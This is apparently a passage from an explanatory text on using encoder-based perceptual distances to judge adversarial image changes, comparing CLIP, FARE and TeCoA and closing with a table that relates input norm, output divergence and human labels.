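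This makes encoder-based distances more useful, but their quality still depends on the encoder. A larger CLIP model agreed with people less often than the smaller ones, both before and after adversarial training. Fine-tuning on human judgements from NIGHTS raised agreement on that collection to about 95% for both the original CLIP and the FARE version, and adversarial training then helped only under attack.

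The best encoder for one task can also be worse at another. Croce and colleagues built a filter that recognises pornographic images by finding the most similar image in a labelled collection. TeCoA had beaten FARE on NIGHTS, but in this filter it recognised only 79.0% of pornographic images, while FARE recognised 92.2%. Fine-tuning FARE on NIGHTS lowered its rate to 85.0%.

The distances are also vulnerable to attack. On BAPPS, the attacked distances in the table agree with people at most 27% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance that never confuses a change of content with a harmless one would require an encoder that already solves the task.

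The encoder should also be independent of the network under test. If both ignore the same change, the perceptual distance and the output divergence will both be small, which will look like confirmation that the change is minor. A different encoder reduces this risk, but Sharif and colleagues also recommend studies with people, at least until better measures exist.

### Norm, divergence and the human label

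The following table combines the two measures with the label people give the changed image. It applies to a network that assigns high probability to its top label, so a change in that label means a large divergence.

| Input norm | Output divergence | People give the same label | People give a different label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Faint noise on a 3 leaves the output at "3". It is still a 3, so the output is right. | A grey stroke turns a 1 into a 4, but rounding removes it. It is now a 4, so the output is wrong. |
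| Small | Large | A faint pattern on a cat changes the output to "truck". It is still a cat, so the output is wrong. | Editing a few pixels turns a 3 into a 5, and the output changes to "5". It is now a 5, so the output is right. |
| Large | Small | A dog moves a few pixels to the left, and the output stays at "dog". It is still a dog, so the output is right. | An image of one object has the class scores of another. People see a new object, so the output is wrong. |
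| Large | Large | A slight rotation of a dog changes the output to "cat". It is still a dog, so the output is wrong. | A truck replaces a cat, and the output changes to "truck". It is now a truck, so the output is right. |
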